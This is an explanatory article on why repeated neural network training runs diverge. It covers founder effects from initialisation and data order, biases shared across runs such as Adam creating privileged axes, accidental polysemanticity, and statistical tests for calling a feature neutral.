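In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues investigated when batch noise stops affecting which low-loss region a network ends up in. They trained a network for a while, made two copies and finished training them on differently ordered batches. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two final networks. A rise in the middle, called a barrier, suggests that the copies ended in separate low-loss regions. They found barriers between copies made at the start of training, but not between copies made after an early period.

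Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed batch noise by training two copies of a network on the same batches in the same order. The only difference was a small change to the parameters of one copy. In a standard image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. After half of training, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Using wider, shallower networks and increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start made training less sensitive, but did not remove the effect.

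Unlike drifting populations, which keep diverging for many generations, repeated training runs diverge mostly very early in training. This is closer to a founder effect, although the founder is the network after a small fraction of training rather than at its random initialisation. Two runs with identical initial parameters can still diverge during the first few batches, so the initialisation alone may predict very little.

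A barrier can separate two networks that work the same way. In the a·b·x model, (4, 1) and (1, 4) compute the same function, but halfway between them, at (2.5, 2.5), the output is 6.25x instead of 4x. For an input of 1, half the squared error there is about 2.5, compared with zero at both ends. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's. This did not lower the barriers, although a better matching method might have. They also found that earlier and larger changes made the networks' internal responses to images less alike.

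### Starting point and data order

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters in groups of five, varying the initialisation, the data order or both. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. The butterfly effect, in which any small early change is enough to produce nearly the full spread, could explain the shortfall. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

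Initialisation and data order also affect behaviour that the training loss does not measure. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared five initialisations and three data orders. Neither factor affected accuracy on familiar kinds of example, but both changed accuracy on unfamiliar kinds, by similar amounts. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell apart the writing of models trained on identical text, whether they differed only in initialisation or only in data order.

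Clearer evidence of a founder effect comes from subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up another's preference from data that never mentions it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teacher models to prefer a particular animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They counted a student as affected if it gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control student did. For a family of small language models called Pythia, the results were:

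| What teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialisation only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Students that shared only an initialisation with the teacher were more than twice as likely to be affected as students that shared neither initialisation nor data order. The starting parameters therefore still had an effect after 143,000 steps of training. Sharing the data order had no such effect on the share of students affected.

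The founder effect does not seem to be universal. In another model family, OLMo, 37% of students trained on different text from the teacher were affected, whether or not they shared its initialisation. The training recipe probably matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, concludes that the initialisation affects final performance only if the rest of the training procedure preserves its influence.

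### Fifty language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs learned in similar phases at similar times. Only two of the 50 had unusual accuracy, both at the largest size, and their loss had spiked during training. These two were not neutral variants, because their loss differed.

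Other runs of the same size scored about equally well but often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, it was about 0.5. On questions with four options, chance agreement is 25% if the answers are evenly spread, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62.5% of the time. Accuracy scores don't show these differences, just as a rank-abundance curve doesn't show which species are common.

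Causes shared by all the runs therefore explain how well these models perform and when they learn, but not every answer they give. The 50 runs cannot show whether the rest comes from the initial parameters or from chance during training, because each new seed changed both those parameters and how documents were packed into batches.

### Founder effects in modular addition

A single network trained on modular addition shows both a founder effect and a shared bias. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's weights settle into a wave with one of 11 possible frequencies. They proved that, in a simplified version of the network, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner is the one with the largest initial magnitude and the best initial match between the phases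 of its incoming and outgoing weights.

A small head start can decide such a competition. Suppose, for example, that each frequency grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. Two frequencies that start at sizes 0.11 and 0.10 reach 11 and 1 by time 9, so the first goes from 10% larger than the second to 11 times as large.

The frequency a neuron carries is therefore a founder effect, and the proof does not involve batch noise. When the network has enough neurons, all 11 frequencies appear, and the phases within each frequency spread out evenly, so the errors of individual neurons cancel. The layer as a whole therefore reaches nearly the same solution in every run, even though the frequency of any one neuron looks random across runs.

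According to Sager and colleagues, researchers found in 2023 that changing the architecture, training settings or seed could lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. In their own experiments, Sager and colleagues found that only the size of the circuit differed.

They also showed that one can test for a founder effect without many repeated runs. They took networks that had already learned addition with a concentrated circuit and continued training them with equalised gradients. The circuit spread over more neurons, while accuracy on new sums stayed above 95%. If the starting point had permanently fixed the circuit's size, changing the training rule so late should not have altered it. These networks also trained on the whole training set at every step, so data order could not have affected the result.

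### Neurons that share features by accident

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and aeroplanes, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is adaptationist, that a network with more features to represent than neurons benefits from using one neuron for several features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, showed that polysemanticity can also arise by accident in a network with more neurons than features.

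A small network learns to reproduce its input, in which only one feature is active at a time. A penalty on neuron activity makes each feature concentrate on a single neuron, usually the one it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start. Sometimes two features concentrate on the same neuron. If both connect to it with a weight of +1, activating one feature also produces the other in the output, and training moves one of them to another neuron. If the weights are +1 and −1, activating the first feature gives 1 at its own output and −1 at the other's, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The output is then correct, so reducing the loss doesn't require separating the features.

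This account predicts that about n²/(4m) neurons will be shared, given n features and m neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the pairs with the same favourite have opposite signs. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and only 4 in a layer of 4,096. It fitted experiments across this range well.

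The evidence here supports a founder effect, because the overlap exists at initialisation and training only strengthens it. The main objection is that the features never occur together in this model. If a picture contained both a dog and an aeroplane, the +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would detect neither. Sharing would then raise the loss, and training might undo it. Most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but those rare cases may still matter over a long training run.

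The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that features sometimes overlap by chance, but that a neuron's mixed responses do not show whether chance or a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. Repeated training runs could help identify the cause, because pairs of features that form by chance should differ between initialisations, whereas pairs that form because of a benefit that depends on the data should tend to recur.

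Such a test would have to allow for coincidences. With 1,024 neurons, a given pair of features has a 1 in 2,048 chance of sharing a neuron in any one run. But 256 features make 32,640 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair will share a neuron in two runs out of ten is about 30%. The chance that any pair will share a neuron in three of the ten runs is about 1 in 2,200, so a pair that did would be good evidence that the sharing was not a coincidence.

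### Axes made by the optimiser

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating this list and adjusting the layers' weights to match doesn't change the function the model computes, so no position should matter more than another. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes took extreme values.

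The researchers compared these values with a null distribution. If features pointed in random directions, the numbers in the stream should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis measures how far extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For example, 99 values of 1 or −1 and one value of 20 have a kurtosis of more than 60. In the model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same numbers.

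To find the cause of the extreme values, Elhage and colleagues then replaced the one operation in the model that depends on the axes, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need these axes to compute accurately. They also trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the stream through its own fixed random rotation. This model reached essentially the same loss as the original with hardly any extreme values, so learning did not require the preferred axes either.

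That left Adam as the main suspected cause, because its path depends on how the parameter axes are oriented, unlike SGD's. Adam divides each parameter's slope by the typical size of that parameter's recent slopes. If the slopes along two axes are 3 and 4, SGD moves straight down the slope, while Adam's first step goes equally far along both axes. If the axes were turned so that the whole slope lay along one of them, Adam would also move straight down.

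Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, but later experiments support them. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD and momentum. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but made it track gradients in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the extreme values.

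Changing the suspected cause removed the effect, which is strong evidence for a shared bias. The bias explains why some positions stand out, but Adam applies the same rule to every position, so which ones stand out probably depends on the random initialisation or on batch noise. One could test which of the two is responsible by fixing the initialisation and varying the data order.

One objection is that the axes may be useful during training even if the finished model does not need them. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space. In the experiment by Caples and Neuhaus, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. Adam's dependence on the axes may therefore help training. The extreme values could still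 be a by-product of that dependence, like spandrels, since the model with a separate rotation for every layer learned equally well with almost none of them.

### The same picture from different networks

The two networks that draw the same skull responded differently when Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights control recognisable features, such as how wide the mouth opens, and the skull usually stays symmetrical. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense, and the skull becomes symmetrical only in the network's last layer.

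Kumar and colleagues checked whether the SGD network is equally orderly but uses rotated coordinates, like McCann's transformers. They redrew the neurons' activity along different axes, and they also changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of axes. In both tests, the evolved network varied in orderly ways and the SGD network did not.

Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other pictures, and SGD also produced disorderly networks when all the neurons were ReLUs. This suggests a bias shared by all conventional training, but the comparison can't show its source. The evolved networks grew new neurons as they evolved, and people selected them by picking images they liked, without a fixed target. Any of these differences from SGD could matter, and each picture has only one evolutionary history. Kumar and colleagues say that SGD need not always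 produce such disorder, and that other methods might also produce it when they aim at a single fixed target.

Later experiments with many random starts are more informative about the cause. In *Learning the identity* (2026), researchers trained simple models to copy their input. SGD reached similar solutions from different initialisations, and individual layers often did something far from copying. This is evidence of a shared bias towards one way of dividing the work between layers. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that the fraction of random initialisations leading to an orderly solution instead of a fractured one depended on the network's width and depth, and was highest near one combination of the two. The architecture therefore determined how likely an orderly solution was, while the starting point or chance during training determined which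 runs reached one.

The disorder is neutral for drawing the skull, but it can affect later training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested both kinds of network over 20 cycles of further training. The orderly networks lost a little of their original ability, and the SGD networks lost theirs much faster. The SGD networks forgot much less when the new task only required scaling their output, which their structure already allowed.

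Yang and Park showed directly that internal differences can cause differences in later learning. When they trained two of their poorly generalising transformers to imitate the internal activity of one of the best, the two models' accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate only the better model's outputs left accuracy at about 0.07.

Whether the disorder counts as neutral also depends on the loss. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the loss that favours regular internal patterns. Two networks that draw the same picture could then have different losses.

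### Before calling a feature neutral

To show that a feature is neutral, a researcher has to change it and find that the loss stays the same. Replacing the feature with the proposed alternative is a better test than deleting it. Deleting circuit A would raise the loss even if circuit B would have done equally well. Deletion can also hide the effect of a component that matters, because other components may compensate for its loss (self-repair).

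The comparison should use the same network and the same examples before and after the change, because comparing separate runs is much less sensitive. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.008, a comparison of five runs of each kind could easily miss a difference of 0.002. That difference could still affect training within each run, so the feature would not be neutral.

The examples also have to include rare ones. Suppose the neuron shared by dogs and aeroplanes adds 2 to the loss on one image in 10,000. The average loss rises by only 0.0002, and a sample of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such image. A sample needs about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers should also check the largest changes on single examples, because gains and losses can cancel in the average.

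A feature that passes these tests can still have a systematic cause, as the extreme values in the residual stream do. To claim that nothing favoured a feature, a researcher must show that its frequency across runs matches a null distribution stated in advance. The formula n²/4m is a good example because the experiments could have contradicted it. The null distribution doesn't have to give every alternative an equal share. If random parameters produce one circuit three times as often as another, as can happen with the functions measured by P(f), the right null distribution may be a 75 to 25 split.

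A match is weak evidence if there are few runs. A split of 14 to 6 in 20 runs is compatible both with equal odds and with one circuit being four times as likely as the other. The runs also have to be independent. The founder-effect column of the invented example has 100 runs but only four independent results, because each initialisation determined the outcome of all 25 of its runs.
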